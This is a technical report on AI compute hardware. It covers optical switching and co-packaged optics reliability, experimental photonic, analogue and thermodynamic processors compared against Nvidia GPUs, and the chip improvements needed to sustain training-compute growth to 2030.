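An ordinary network switch turns incoming light into electrical signals, reads the address on each packet of data and turns the data back into light. Google's optical circuit switch skips these steps. *Mission Apollo* (Urata, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes how light leaves a fibre through a lens, bounces off two tiny mirrors and enters the fibre that leads to its destination. Each mirror tilts about two axes, so the switch can connect any of 136 inputs to any of 136 outputs. A camera records a separate infrared beam that bounces off the same mirrors, and software uses the image to correct the mirrors' angles.

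The mirrors take milliseconds to move, which is far too slow for routing individual messages, so Google sets the paths once for each training job. But the switch draws at most 108 watts and adds almost no delay. It also works at any data rate, so Google can keep the same switch when installing faster links.

Google's TPU v4 machine joins 4,096 chips in 64 racks through 48 of these switches. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) reports that the whole optical network, including modules and fibre, accounts for less than 5% of the machine's cost and less than 3% of its power. An optical link costs more than ten times as much as an electrical one, but only a quarter of the links between chips are optical, because copper connects the 64 chips within each rack. Google's Hot Chips (2025) slides show the same mix of copper and optical links in racks of its newer Ironwood TPUs.

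These are scale-up links, so Google has shown that optical scale-up works in service, though with plug-in modules. Jouppi and colleagues say one large language model trained on TPU v4 at an average of about 60% of peak speed, above the 40% that estimates usually assume. In their examples, rearranging the links to suit the model and adjusting its other settings made training 1.2 to 2.3 times faster. This compares optical arrangements with each other, so it doesn't show how much faster optics is than copper.

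The switches also let Google work around broken machines. A job on 1,024 chips needs 256 host computers. If each host works 99.5% of the time and they fail independently, a fixed group of 256 is fully working only 28% of the time. With optical switches, Google can assemble the group from any 16 working racks. Jouppi and colleagues calculate that the machine can then run three such jobs at once, using 75% of its chips, even if hosts work only 99% of the time. Amin Vahdat said in an October 2026 interview that the switches can redirect light to a spare rack within milliseconds, according to 张's *谷歌AI基建主管谈：Agent重塑基建、光网络突破、终极物理瓶颈和未来10年的算力形态*. The job may still have to return to its last checkpoint and repeat some work.

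Google used another company's switches for several years, but Urata and colleagues say it could not maintain their quality at scale. Google therefore designed its own and had installed tens of thousands by 2022. The high-voltage electronics that tilt the mirrors are among the parts most likely to cause problems, so the design lets technicians replace them separately.

Optical links still fail regularly. According to the trade site Converge Digest, Urata has put the daily failure rate as low as 0.004%, or 40 failures a day for every million links. A single TPU v4 machine has 6,144 fibre connections to its switches, so at that rate it would lose one or two links a week.

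### Huawei's 384-chip system

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses optics much more heavily, joining 384 Ascend 910C accelerators into one scale-up group with plug-in optical modules. This lets Huawei make up for weaker chips by using more of them. In 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that the system drew about 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for an Nvidia GB200 rack, and did about 1.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic. Each operation therefore took about 2.3 times as much energy.

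The optics explain only a small part of that difference, and most of it comes from the chips and other hardware. SemiAnalysis counted 6,912 modules, each carrying 400 gigabits per second. At the 10 to 21 picojoules per bit that plug-in modules typically need, they would draw 28 to 58 kilowatts, or 5% to 10% of the system's total power. Without any of the modules, the system would still use more than twice as much energy per operation as Nvidia's. CloudMatrix is therefore weak evidence that optical scale-up must be wasteful. It does show that a company can build a group of this size with ordinary modules if it accepts the extra power use.

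### CPO switches reach customers

In July 2026, TrendForce reported that Nvidia had started shipping small numbers of its Spectrum-X CPO switch to selected partners and that Broadcom was continuing limited shipments of its Bailly switch (Telecompaper, *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*). TrendForce expects larger volumes in 2027 and 2028 (许, *TrendForce：英伟达、博通CPO交换机展开小量出货，光引擎良率、先进封装产能成关键因素*). Few suppliers can make optical engines with acceptable yields, and the switches need advanced packaging that AI chip makers also want.

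The largest announced installation is Lambda's 10,000-GPU network in Quebec. Photonics Online's *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches* reports that Lambda compared the network with plug-in optics and found the same throughput. Delays were 3.8% lower within a rack and 10.1% lower across the largest group Lambda tested. The network's optics also ran cooler, at a median of 36°C compared with 51°C for the plug-in optics.

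The same press release advertises "up to 15x higher reliability" but gives no count of failures. Nvidia had earlier claimed a tenfold improvement on the grounds that the switches have fewer parts that can fail. Lambda said the network was running in production around the time of Nvidia's GTC conference in the spring. A record of failures in service may therefore exist, but neither company has published one.

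### What Meta's tests measured

The best public evidence on reliability comes from Meta, which has tested Broadcom's Bailly switches since 2025. The results are in "device-hours", where one device is a single 400-gigabit port. Each switch has the equivalent of 128 such ports, so 15 switches build up device-hours very quickly:

| Device-hours | Time for 15 switches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | About 3 weeks | No failed links |
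| 4 million | About 3 months | No errors beyond repair |
| 15 million | About 11 months | One failure per 2.6 million device-hours |

In October 2025, Broadcom (2025) announced the first milestone, one million hours without a "link flap", in which a link briefly drops out and then recovers. Meta also looked for blocks of data with too many errors for the link's error correction to repair. The correction can fix up to 15 faulty symbols per block, and in the first million hours Meta recorded only one case with more than ten.

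Patel and colleagues report that, by the 15-million-hour mark, CPO had averaged 2.6 million device-hours between failures, compared with 0.5 to 1 million for plug-in modules. Plug-in modules across Meta's whole fleet averaged 550,000, so CPO ran almost five times as long between failures. Google's failure rate of 0.004% a day equals one failure per 600,000 hours, which suggests that Meta's plug-in modules were not unusually unreliable.

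The CPO figure implies only about six failures, so the true average time between failures could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 6.8 million hours. Even the low end is twice the fleet average for plug-in modules. ServeTheHome reports that plug-in modules also failed significantly more often than CPO in Broadcom's own stress tests. Micas, which builds switches around Bailly, reported 4 million hours without a link flap in customer trials, according to Converge Digest, though these hours may overlap with Meta's.

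According to Converge Digest, Drew Alduino, who runs optical infrastructure at Meta, said that all the CPO failures in the first 15 million hours were repairable. But 15 switches running for 11 months amount to about 13 switch-years, which is too little to show that irreparable faults are rare. Even if 20% of switches suffered such a fault each year, a test of that size would have a 7% chance of finding none. Patel and colleagues mention a much lower rate of 0.06%, but a test of 15 switches can't confirm it.

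Meta also ran the switches in a laboratory, where temperatures may vary less than in a working data centre and fewer people disturb the fibres. Nobody knows how much dust will collect inside CPO switches over several years, and the next generation uses a different type of optics. Alduino added that failed parts are not the best measure, because software faults and brief resets can interrupt a training job even when all the hardware works.

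Meta has since passed 50 million device-hours with a second set of CPO systems. Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026) reports that early results were again better than for plug-in modules, but in March Alduino said Meta needed longer-term data before settling on a failure rate. TrendForce describes Meta as having validated the switches for deployment, whereas Alduino said the industry knew it could build such systems but still had to decide whether to do so.

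### Why one failure can take out many links

In Nvidia's ordinary switch, each plug-in module serves two ports, so a failed module takes down at most two links, and the network can usually route the data around them.

Technicians can also replace the laser units in CPO switches, but each unit supplies several ports. Lambda's *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us* describes Nvidia's Quantum-X switch, which has 18 laser units that feed eight ports each. A failed unit can therefore take out four times as many ports as a failed module. If such failures were one-fifth as common as module failures and took as long to repair, the network would lose only about 20% less capacity.

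A fault inside the package is worse, because a technician can't reach the optical engine. Replacing a Broadcom Bailly switch disconnects all 64 of its 800-gigabit-per-second ports, including the healthy ones. An operator needs either spare switches or enough spare capacity to keep jobs running during the repair. Meta is looking at designs that technicians could repair on site.

### From 70% of a link to a few percent of a cluster

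The claimed saving of 70% comes from Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency*, which says a plug-in interface often draws 30 watts and co-packaged optics (CPO) draw "as low as 9W". This compares a typical figure with a best case, but the resulting saving is close to other estimates. Meta put a plug-in module at 15 watts and Broadcom's CPO at 5.4 watts for 800 gigabits per second, a saving of about 65%. SemiAnalysis estimated a saving of 73% for Nvidia's switch. Nvidia's wattages are about twice Meta's, probably because they are for 1.6 terabits per second.

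The saving for a whole switch is smaller, because the chip that directs the data still needs power. Lambda lists 3.95 kilowatts for Nvidia's CPO switch and 7 kilowatts for a standard one, a reduction of 44%. Only about half of that reduction comes from the optics. Simpler electrical interfaces and liquid cooling in place of fans may account for the rest.

Links are also a small part of a cluster's total power. Patel and colleagues modelled 200,000 GB300 GPUs on a network with three layers of switches and found that the cluster would draw 435 megawatts, of which optical modules would use 17, or 3.9%. Cutting the modules' power by 70% would save 2.7% of the total. Their full calculation gives 2%, partly because some modules would remain in a separate part of the network. If CPO switches with more ports let the operator remove a layer of switches, the saving rises to 4%.

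Lambda calculates that co-packaged optics would free 658 kilowatts in a cluster of 10,368 GPUs, enough to power 470 more. But that estimate counts only the 1,400 watts each GPU draws. In the SemiAnalysis model, each GPU needs about 2,200 watts, including its share of the servers and network, so the saving would power about 300 more.

| Basis | Cluster power saved | Extra computing from the same power |
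|---|---|---|
| Google's TPU v4, if CPO saved 70% of all its optical power | Under 2.1% | About 2% |
| SemiAnalysis model, three layers | 2% | 2% |
| SemiAnalysis model, two layers in place of three | 4% | 4% |
| Lambda's figures, 10,368 GPUs | 2.9% | 3% |
| Lambda's figures, 41,472 GPUs | 4.9% | 5% |

Only Google's share comes from a machine in service, and the others are calculated. The last row is higher than the SemiAnalysis estimates because Lambda assumes a larger saving per switch and a big cluster needs more switches per GPU. Even a 5% gain in computing equals less than three weeks of growth at 2.5x a year.

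The financial saving is similar. Patel and colleagues estimate that CPO lowers the cost of a whole cluster by 3%, or by up to 7% if the network has one less layer. The optical engines and lasers for one switch cost about $35,000 to $40,000 to make, compared with $72,000 for the plug-in modules they replace. But if the switch maker adds its usual margin, the buyer pays $80,000 to $90,000. Customers also lose the ability to make module suppliers compete for their business. Patel and colleagues therefore expect large cloud companies to adopt CPO slowly for scale-out links.

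### What scale-up links have yet to show

CPO could make a larger difference on scale-up links, which carry far more data, but the evidence is much thinner.

Patel and colleagues thought suppliers could not deliver the tens of millions of optical connections that Nvidia would need for Rubin Ultra in 2027, which is one reason they expect Nvidia to switch to optical links with Feynman. Another sign of the timing is that Celestial AI, which makes optical links, hopes to reach $1 billion in annual sales by the end of 2028. Patel and colleagues expect most of those sales to come from Amazon's Trainium 4.

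**Price.** The costs above are for network switches. An optical engine beside a GPU has to compete with copper cables instead of plug-in modules.

If optics are built into a GPU's package, a fault there could mean replacing the processor and its scarce HBM as well. Larger groups of GPUs also have many more links that can fail. The 512-GPU group that Lightmatter modelled would have about 82,000 ports of 400 gigabits per second, counting both ends of each link. At Meta's failure rate for co-packaged optics (CPO), each group would have one port failure every 32 hours, and a training run on 32,768 GPUs would have two an hour. The system would need spare links that take over without stopping the job.

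Lightmatter's reported gains in training speed come from its own modelling. Lambda measured delays and throughput on a scale-out network, so its results are weak evidence about scale-up links. A direct test would be to train or serve the same AI model on the same GPUs, once with copper scale-up links and once with CPO, and include the time lost to failures.

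## Do experimental processors match complete digital systems?

Light already carries data between AI chips in working data centres, but processors that compute with light are still prototypes, as are thermodynamic chips and most analogue ones. The published demonstrations fall far short of running a large language model. Lightmatter's photonic processor, the most complete demonstration, does about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, roughly 40% of what an Nvidia B200 does with 16-bit numbers. The large advantages developers advertise come from projections and simulations.

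### Lightmatter's photonic processor

In April 2025, Nature published papers on two unusually large photonic processors. Lightmatter's processor combines six chips in one package, with about a million photonic components and 50 billion transistors. Each of its four optical cores multiplies 128 inputs by a 128-by-128 table of weights. Lightmatter reports that the processor performs 65.5 trillion operations per second, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. At that speed, each core does 500 million of these matrix multiplications per second.

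The processor ran ResNet, which recognises images, BERT, which interprets text, and a DeepMind program that plays Atari games. Lightmatter says it ran them unmodified and with accuracy close to that of 32-bit digital hardware. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026) report in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* that a small version of ResNet reached 97.8% of the digital accuracy on a standard set of small photographs. According to heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*, the processor reached 90% of a conventional processor's accuracy on image classification, but just under 30% on natural-language questions.

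heise online also quotes an outside expert, Mario Chemnitz of the University of Jena, who calculated that the processor was three times faster than Nvidia's A100 and about level with the H100. Those ratios can't refer to peak speed, since an H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 15 times as many. Even the V100 of 2017 does 125 trillion. Chemnitz added that Lightmatter had not disclosed enough for a conclusive evaluation.

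The gap in energy efficiency is smaller. Lightmatter's processor performs 0.82 trillion operations per joule, based on its speed and total power of 79.6 watts. With 16-bit numbers, the V100 performs about 0.4 trillion, the H100 1.4 trillion and the B200 2.1 trillion. But Lightmatter's "16-bit" format uses one scale factor for a whole block of numbers, and the analogue multiplication has lower precision. The B200's 8-bit figure of 4.2 trillion may therefore be a fairer comparison, which would make the digital chip about five times as efficient.

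The power figures also cover different components. The B200's 1,200 watts include its HBM and its links to other chips, but not the rest of the server. Lightmatter doesn't say how much memory, if any, its 78 watts include. Its server holds up to eight photonic processors, plus two ordinary Intel processors that also need power. Lasers turn only part of their electricity into light, so if the 78 watts exclude the lasers, the true total is several watts higher. However, Lightmatter's control chips use an old 12-nanometre process, and chips made with a newer process would need less energy.

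### PACE and the photonic chips of 2026

The other Nature paper, by Hua and colleagues at the company Lightelligence, presents PACE, which has more than 16,000 photonic components and a 64-by-64 table of weights. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, explains how it works. Each input is either light or dark. After each multiplication, electronic circuits compare the totals with set thresholds, turn the results into a new pattern of light and dark, and send it through again until the pattern settles. The final pattern is a solution to an optimisation problem, such as one in logistics.

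PACE takes about 3 nanoseconds per round, and Liu and colleagues, who work at Lightelligence, say it finds solutions about a hundred times faster than commercial GPUs. Dumé reports a factor of 500 and a solution time of 5 nanoseconds, but that is only long enough for one full round, so it is probably the delay of a single step. The advantage depends on the problem being small. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication on an A100, and in little more than that time the GPU can do thousands of times more arithmetic than PACE's table requires. PACE is good evidence for low delay, but little evidence about the energy or speed of language models.

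Lightelligence has since released PACE 2, a card with a 128-by-128 table and over 40,000 photonic components. Its *company profile* calls the card the first use of the technology in "complex commercial models", a vendor's description rather than a benchmark result.

Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) built a rack-mounted photonic system with nine inputs and three outputs, described in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*. It recognised 98% of handwritten digits but only 72% of small photographs, in a test on 400 images. A single multiplication was off by about 19%, and averaging four repetitions reduced the error to 11%.

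The system can hold only 27 weights at a time, and changing them takes 62 milliseconds. The network for photographs has about 212,000 weights, so loading all of them once takes at least eight minutes. A large batch of images can share each reload. Meyer and colleagues attribute the delay to slow control electronics rather than the optical parts. They project a total power of 2.5 watts in continuous use, which gives an efficiency of 0.022 trillion operations per joule. The converters and amplifiers would use most of that power.

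*General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence* (Ning, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses attention, which most photonic designs handle badly because both sets of numbers being multiplied keep changing. The chip encodes the sum of two numbers in one beam and their difference in another. The beams respond to the squares of these signals, and subtracting one result from the other leaves four times the product. For 3 and 2, this gives 5² − 1² = 24, which is 4 × 6.

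Ning and colleagues used the chip for the attention multiplications of a language model with 25.8 million weights, at 5-bit precision, and ran everything else on digital processors. The text it produced stayed on topic but drifted in meaning and contained errors, which they say is expected from such a small model. The chip takes new inputs only 12,500 times per second because it relies on tiny heaters. They project 4.6 trillion operations per joule for attention and 9.5 trillion for fixed weights, but only if the modulators were roughly a million times faster.

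### Microsoft's analogue optical computer

Microsoft's machine avoids most conversions between analogue and digital by keeping the signal analogue for many steps in a row. Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025), in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, describe a loop in which light does the multiplications and analogue electronics do everything else. Each trip around the loop takes about 20 nanoseconds, and the machine converts the signal to digital form only once it stops changing. Repetition also makes the result less sensitive to noise, because each trip pulls the signal back towards the same end point.

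The machine has 16 light sources, 16 detectors and 256 weights of 9 bits each. It can handle 4,096 weights by running 16 small networks in turn. It classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and when it used 256 weights, its answers matched a digital simulation's 99.8% of the time. But an ordinary digital layer first reduced each image from 784 numbers to 16. That layer has 12,544 weights, about 50 times as many as the 256 in the optical part.

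Kalinin and colleagues project 500 trillion 8-bit operations per joule for a future machine, compared with 4.5 trillion for the best GPUs. The calculation assumes 100 million weights in 25 modules that run at 2 gigahertz and draw 800 watts altogether:

100 million weights × 2 operations × 2 billion times per second = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

Dividing by 800 watts gives the 500 trillion. The estimate assumes improved hardware in which each module can handle both positive and negative weights. Otherwise, according to the paper, 100 million weights would take 50 modules. The larger uncertainty is the increase from 256 weights to 100 million, a factor of 390,000.

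### Analogue in-memory chips

IBM and Micron have the most advanced result for storing weights. In *3D-NAND-CIM*, Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026) bonded a chip of converters and control circuits onto a wafer of 3D flash memory, which stacks its cells in many layers. They programmed each cell to one of 16 levels and loaded an image-recognition network with 11 million weights. The chip did all the network's weight multiplications, and software did the other operations. Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 96.0% on a test with ten categories and from 79.8% to 76.6% on one with a hundred.

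The prototype flash chip fits 4.8 million weights into a square millimetre, about 70 times as many as an earlier IBM chip for speech recognition. At that density, a trillion weights would take up about three silicon wafers, compared with more than 200 for the earlier chip. Cerebras would need twelve wafers to hold the same number of weights in SRAM at 4 bits each. The flash chip computes with only one layer of cells at a time, but it can go through all 48 in about 17 microseconds.

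Its energy efficiency is less impressive. A single tile, which is one array of cells with its own circuits, performs 4.2 trillion operations per joule. A whole B200 matches that with 8-bit numbers, while the tile's errors are similar to those from 3-bit weights. Earlier analogue tiles, including those in the speech chip, reached about 20 trillion, so the new design increases capacity but not efficiency. Narayanan and colleagues expect to save energy and space by removing test circuits from future versions.

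The language models that have run on analogue in-memory hardware are small. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a demonstration that used ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on a 14-nanometre chip. For larger models, the evidence comes from calculation. Zhao and colleagues adapted two models with 7 to 8 billion weights to flash memory that computes with whole numbers. They tested accuracy on real language models, but used a model of the hardware to estimate that this approach would take 2.7 times less energy than a system with ordinary DRAM for short texts and 6.8 times less for long ones.

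### Thermodynamic and neuromorphic chips

The strongest claim for running language models on thermodynamic hardware is also an estimate. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) redesigns a GPT-2-style model for the company's Z1 chip. Each p-bit connects to only 16 others, and encoding one number takes four p-bits, so each output can depend on only four inputs, compared with hundreds in GPT-2. Extropic found that this sparser model needs about ten times as many operations to reach the same quality. It estimates that each operation on Z1 uses about a thousandth of the energy it would on a GPU, which leaves a hundredfold energy advantage over an H100.

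The tenfold penalty is uncertain. Extropic's training runs used at most about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and it extrapolates that the model would match the smallest GPT-2 at about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 50 times more. The runs also left out the rounding of intermediate results that the chip would require. The penalty is for training, while the energy claim is for running the finished model, where the penalty may differ. Z1 would also need a separate programmable digital chip for the operations it can't do, which Extropic includes in its energy estimate.

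Z1 isn't available yet. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) announced in the summer that the design was ready for manufacture and that customers would get early access in 2027. The company has built dozens of desktop systems around a much smaller chip, X0. Normal Computing is at a similar stage. Its CN101 chip is for linear algebra and random sampling, and its roadmap lists a successor for high-resolution image generation in 2026 and another for video in late 2027 or early 2028.

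Neuromorphic chips are more developed as hardware but less relevant to language models. Patel and Singh list Hala Point, a system of 1,152 Intel chips with 1.15 billion artificial neurons, which Sandia National Laboratories has had since 2024. They also list IBM's NorthPole, with up to five times the H100's energy efficiency on vision tasks. NorthPole is a digital chip that keeps memory close to its arithmetic units, so its efficiency is evidence for brain-inspired layouts rather than analogue computation.

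### The same tests for every device

The efficiency figures look very different once the table shows what each one covers. All of them are for peak speed.

| Device | Numbers | Trillion operations per joule | What the power covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 16-bit | 2.1 | Processor, HBM and links |
| Nvidia B200 | 8-bit | 4.2 | Processor, HBM and links |
| Nvidia B200 | 4-bit | 8.3 | Processor, HBM and links |
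| Lightmatter | 16-bit with shared scale factors | 0.8 | Processor and light; memory and host computer not itemised |
| Meyer and colleagues | Analogue, 19% error | 0.022 | Projected total, mostly converters and amplifiers |
| Narayanan and colleagues | 8-bit inputs, roughly 3-bit weights | 4.2 | One tile |
| Earlier analogue in-memory chips | 8-bit inputs | 5 to 21 | One tile |
| Ning and colleagues | 5-bit | 4.6 to 9.5 | Projection for a faster chip, with converters |
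| Kalinin and colleagues | 8-bit | 500 | Projection for 25 modules |

The only measured results above the B200's are for single tiles. A complete chip also needs energy to move data between tiles, do the remaining operations digitally and store the KV cache.

Efficiency matters little if a device can't hold a model's weights or fetch them quickly enough:

| Device | Weights held at once | Training | Manufacture | Software |
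|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's processor | 65,536 | Not shown | Standard chip processes, prototypes so far | PyTorch and TensorFlow |
| PACE | 4,096 | Not shown | Standard chip processes | Specialised optimisation methods |
| Microsoft's optical computer | 256 | Digital | Common parts, but no compact module yet | Special models, trained on a digital copy of the machine |
| IBM and Micron's flash chip | About 24 million | Digital | Prototypes, bonded chip by chip; bonding whole wafers is a mature process but not yet used here | Non-matrix operations run in ordinary software |
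| Extropic's Z1 | Up to about 500,000 | Digital | Early access in 2027 | Extropic's own tools, partly open source |

Lightmatter's processor has to stream a large model's weights from electronic memory, so it has the same memory problem as a GPU. To run at full speed while generating text for one user, it would have to read about 33 terabytes of one-byte weights per second. That is four times the bandwidth of a B300, which does 76 times as much arithmetic.

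Microsoft and Extropic would instead keep every weight in place. Storing a trillion weights would take 250,000 of Microsoft's planned modules, which would draw about 8 megawatts if all ran at once. Storing them on Extropic's Z1 would take nearly two million chips, assuming that each chip has the 2.1 million connections Extropic describes and that four connections encode one weight. Extropic also lists 216,000 "coupling parameters" per chip, which could mean ten times as many chips. Of these technologies, only flash has measured results that make a very large model look practical, and it would still need DRAM for the KV cache.

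None of these demonstrations trained a model on the new hardware. Lightmatter has the best software, since developers can use their existing models and tools. Extropic and Microsoft ask developers to change their models, so people would have to train new ones before they could use even a good chip.

### The case for judging prototypes by how they scale

Developers reply that small prototypes are bound to look inefficient because each conversion serves fewer multiplications than it would in a larger core. Liu and colleagues argue that speed and efficiency therefore rise quickly with core size, while delay grows slowly.

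The argument is sound, but the required sizes are large. If each channel in the system by Meyer and colleagues kept its present power, a 32-by-32 core would reach about 0.15 trillion operations per joule. Matching a B200 using 8-bit numbers would require a core of roughly 870 by 870. The largest comparable crossbar they cite is 32 by 32, and it had no electronic interface.

Lightmatter starts from a better position. Its team told Dumé that the design could grow to 512 by 512 weights on one die. If converters used all the power, this would raise efficiency fourfold to 3.3 trillion operations per joule, above the B200's 16-bit figure but still below its 8-bit one. The actual gain would be smaller because each added optical component needs a stabilising circuit. The components would also have to shrink. A present core covers about 350 square millimetres, so at the same component size, one with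 16 times as many weights would be about seven times the size of an H100 processor.

Meanwhile, the efficiency of leading digital chips has been improving by 40% a year, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, a rival five years from the market has to become more than five times as efficient just to keep pace. It also has to compete with digital chips built for serving AI models. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says the company's first such chip does more work per unit of power than existing systems and answers faster.

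### Why Lightmatter concentrates on links

Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* describes four racks of production hardware that the company showed in 2025, all built around its Passage links. Its chief executive, Nicholas Harris, explains the focus on links by noting that memory access and data movement take at least as much energy and time as computation. Even a processor that used almost no energy would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved.

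Optical links are also easier to sell because customers can use them to connect existing GPUs without trusting analogue arithmetic or changing any software. Lightmatter's choice suggests that it doesn't expect to sell many photonic processors soon, but it is little evidence of how well they could eventually work. Lightelligence has developed both, releasing its PACE 2 processor alongside its own optical links.

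## How much must hardware improve to keep up the historical rate?

To keep training compute growing 5x a year, chip speed would have to grow about 3x a year, unless runs keep getting longer or developers add chips more quickly than before. In the largest training runs, chip speed has grown only about 1.4x a year. Developers can make up the difference for a few years by giving one run a larger share of the world's chips, so a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 doesn't depend on a breakthrough. Sustaining 2.5x annual growth in the world's supply of new computing power until then looks much harder, because it would cost roughly $8 trillion to $13 trillion in 2030 alone, even if chips keep improving at their past rate.

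### Where the growth came from

Epoch AI split the growth of the largest training runs since 2018 into three parts. The parts' growth rates multiply, so Epoch calculated each part's share from the logarithms of the rates.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69x | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53x | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41x | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6x, less than the 4.2x growth in training compute, because each rate is based on a different set of models, depending on which data were available. Utilization may also have contributed a little, rising about 1.1x a year, but only 22 models had estimates.

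If training runs stop getting longer and the number of chips keeps growing 1.69x a year, performance per chip must grow 3x a year for training compute to keep growing 5x a year. At that pace, the 207-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues thought digital logic had left would last about five years. If training compute grows only 2.5x a year, performance per chip must grow 1.5x a year, which is close to what chips have achieved.

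For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Performance on 16-bit numbers grew 2.5x a year, with the number of chips and the speed of each chip both growing about 1.6x. Hardware cost grew 1.9x a year and power 2.0x. AI chips in general improved only 1.38x a year in 16-bit speed, but the owners of the largest machines tend to buy the newest chips.

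They also bought more expensive chips. If total cost grew 1.9x a year and the number of chips grew 1.6x, each chip and its share of the other equipment cost about 19% more every year. Speed per dollar therefore rose only about 1.3x a year, and speed per watt rose 1.34x. When HBM or packaging limits the number of chips, speed per chip matters most. But at a site with a fixed power supply, a chip that is twice as fast and draws twice the power does not increase the site's total computing speed.

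Performance per dollar has improved faster recently, by 1.49x a year since 2023 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Nearly all of that gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and B300.

### How far runs can lengthen

A developer that wants to release a model on a certain date can start training earlier, but then has to use older chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that hardware improves 1.35x a year per dollar and training methods 3x, or about 4.05x together. The useful training from a run of *D* years is then proportional to:

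*D* ÷ 4.05^*D*

This is largest when *D* is 1 ÷ ln 4.05 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives a range of 6 to 14 months to allow for uncertainty in the growth rates. Recent runs seem to have lasted about two months, so developers could still lengthen them about fourfold, but only once.

### Why runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever

Training compute can grow faster than installed capacity only while the largest run takes a growing share of the world's chips. GPT-6 Astra's training needed the equivalent of about 150,000 H100s for three months, which was probably around 0.5% of the computing power that existed in mid-2026. If runs grow 5x a year and installed capacity 2.5x, that share doubles every year:

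years to reach a given share = ln(that share ÷ present share) ÷ ln(5 ÷ 2.5)

One run would use 4% of the world's computing power after three years and 20% after a little over five. Once the share stops rising, runs of a fixed length can grow only as fast as installed capacity, unless utilization improves.

Devoting even 4% of the world's computing power to one run would be a large commitment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a tenth of the world total. If OpenAI's computing power kept quadrupling every year, GPT-6 Astra's run used about 4% of the company's total. To reach 4% of the world's, OpenAI could double its share of the world total and devote a fifth of its chips to the run. To reach 20%, it might need 40% of the world's chips and have to devote half of them to the run.

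AI developers have used most of their research computing for work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The figures for two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. A developer could move those chips to one giant run, but it could then run fewer experiments to work out how to train the model.

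The starting point also affects when runs reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP:

| Starting point | At 5x a year | At 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, July 2025 | 3.7 years, spring 2029 | 6.5 years, early 2032 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, September 2026 | 3.3 years, early 2030 | 5.9 years, mid-2032 |

### What a single improvement is worth

An improvement that happens once can replace a certain amount of growth. If computing has to grow by a factor of *g* each year, a gain of *G* sustains that growth for:

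years = ln *G* ÷ ln *g*

| Gain | Example | At 5x a year | At 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Slightly more than the highest estimate of what CPO saves a whole cluster | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 2x | Raising utilization from 20% to 40% | 5 months | 9 months |
| 4.3x | Lengthening runs from 2 months to 8.6 | 11 months | 1.6 years |
| 10x | Together AI's estimate for better co-design of software and hardware | 1.4 years | 2.5 years |
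| 207x | Central estimate of the improvement left in digital logic | 3.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 1,000x | Targets of some companies developing new kinds of processor | 4.3 years | 7.5 years |

A thousandfold gain is extremely valuable, but a trend of 5x a year would use it up in little more than four years. A 6% saving on a $50 billion cluster is worth $3 billion, even though it barely affects the growth rate.

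A better chip also takes time to raise total capacity, because it doesn't speed up the chips already installed. When installed capacity grows 2.5x a year, 60% of it is less than a year old. If every chip installed from now on were ten times faster than planned, installed capacity would be 6.4 times its expected level after one year and 8.6 times after two.

### When gains multiply

Gains multiply when they affect different parts of the calculation. Twice as many chips, each twice as fast, can do four times as much training in the same time if memory, links and power keep up.

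The earlier example of 1,000 GB300 racks shows what happens when chips and links don't improve together. The racks compute for 2.5 seconds per batch and exchange gradients for 0.56 seconds, mostly at the same time. Doubling only the link speed therefore saves almost no time. Making only the chips ten times faster cuts the computing to 0.25 seconds, but the exchange still takes 0.56, so training speeds up only about 4.5 times. Doubling the link speed as well cuts the exchange to 0.28 seconds and brings the total speedup to about 9 times.

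Better software, faster memory and faster links can all reduce the time that chips spend waiting, so their gains can overlap. If a chip is at 20% utilization, these improvements together can raise its useful work at most fivefold. Multiplying the gains that different vendors advertise is therefore likely to greatly overstate the total.

### Three cases for 2030

The cost of further growth depends on how fast chips improve between 2026 and 2030. If progress continues at the rates that Pilz and colleagues found, speed per chip grows 1.6x a year, speed per watt 1.34x and speed per dollar 1.32x. If progress slows to half those rates, improvements that would have taken two years take four. If it stops, the chips of 2030 are the same as those of 2026.

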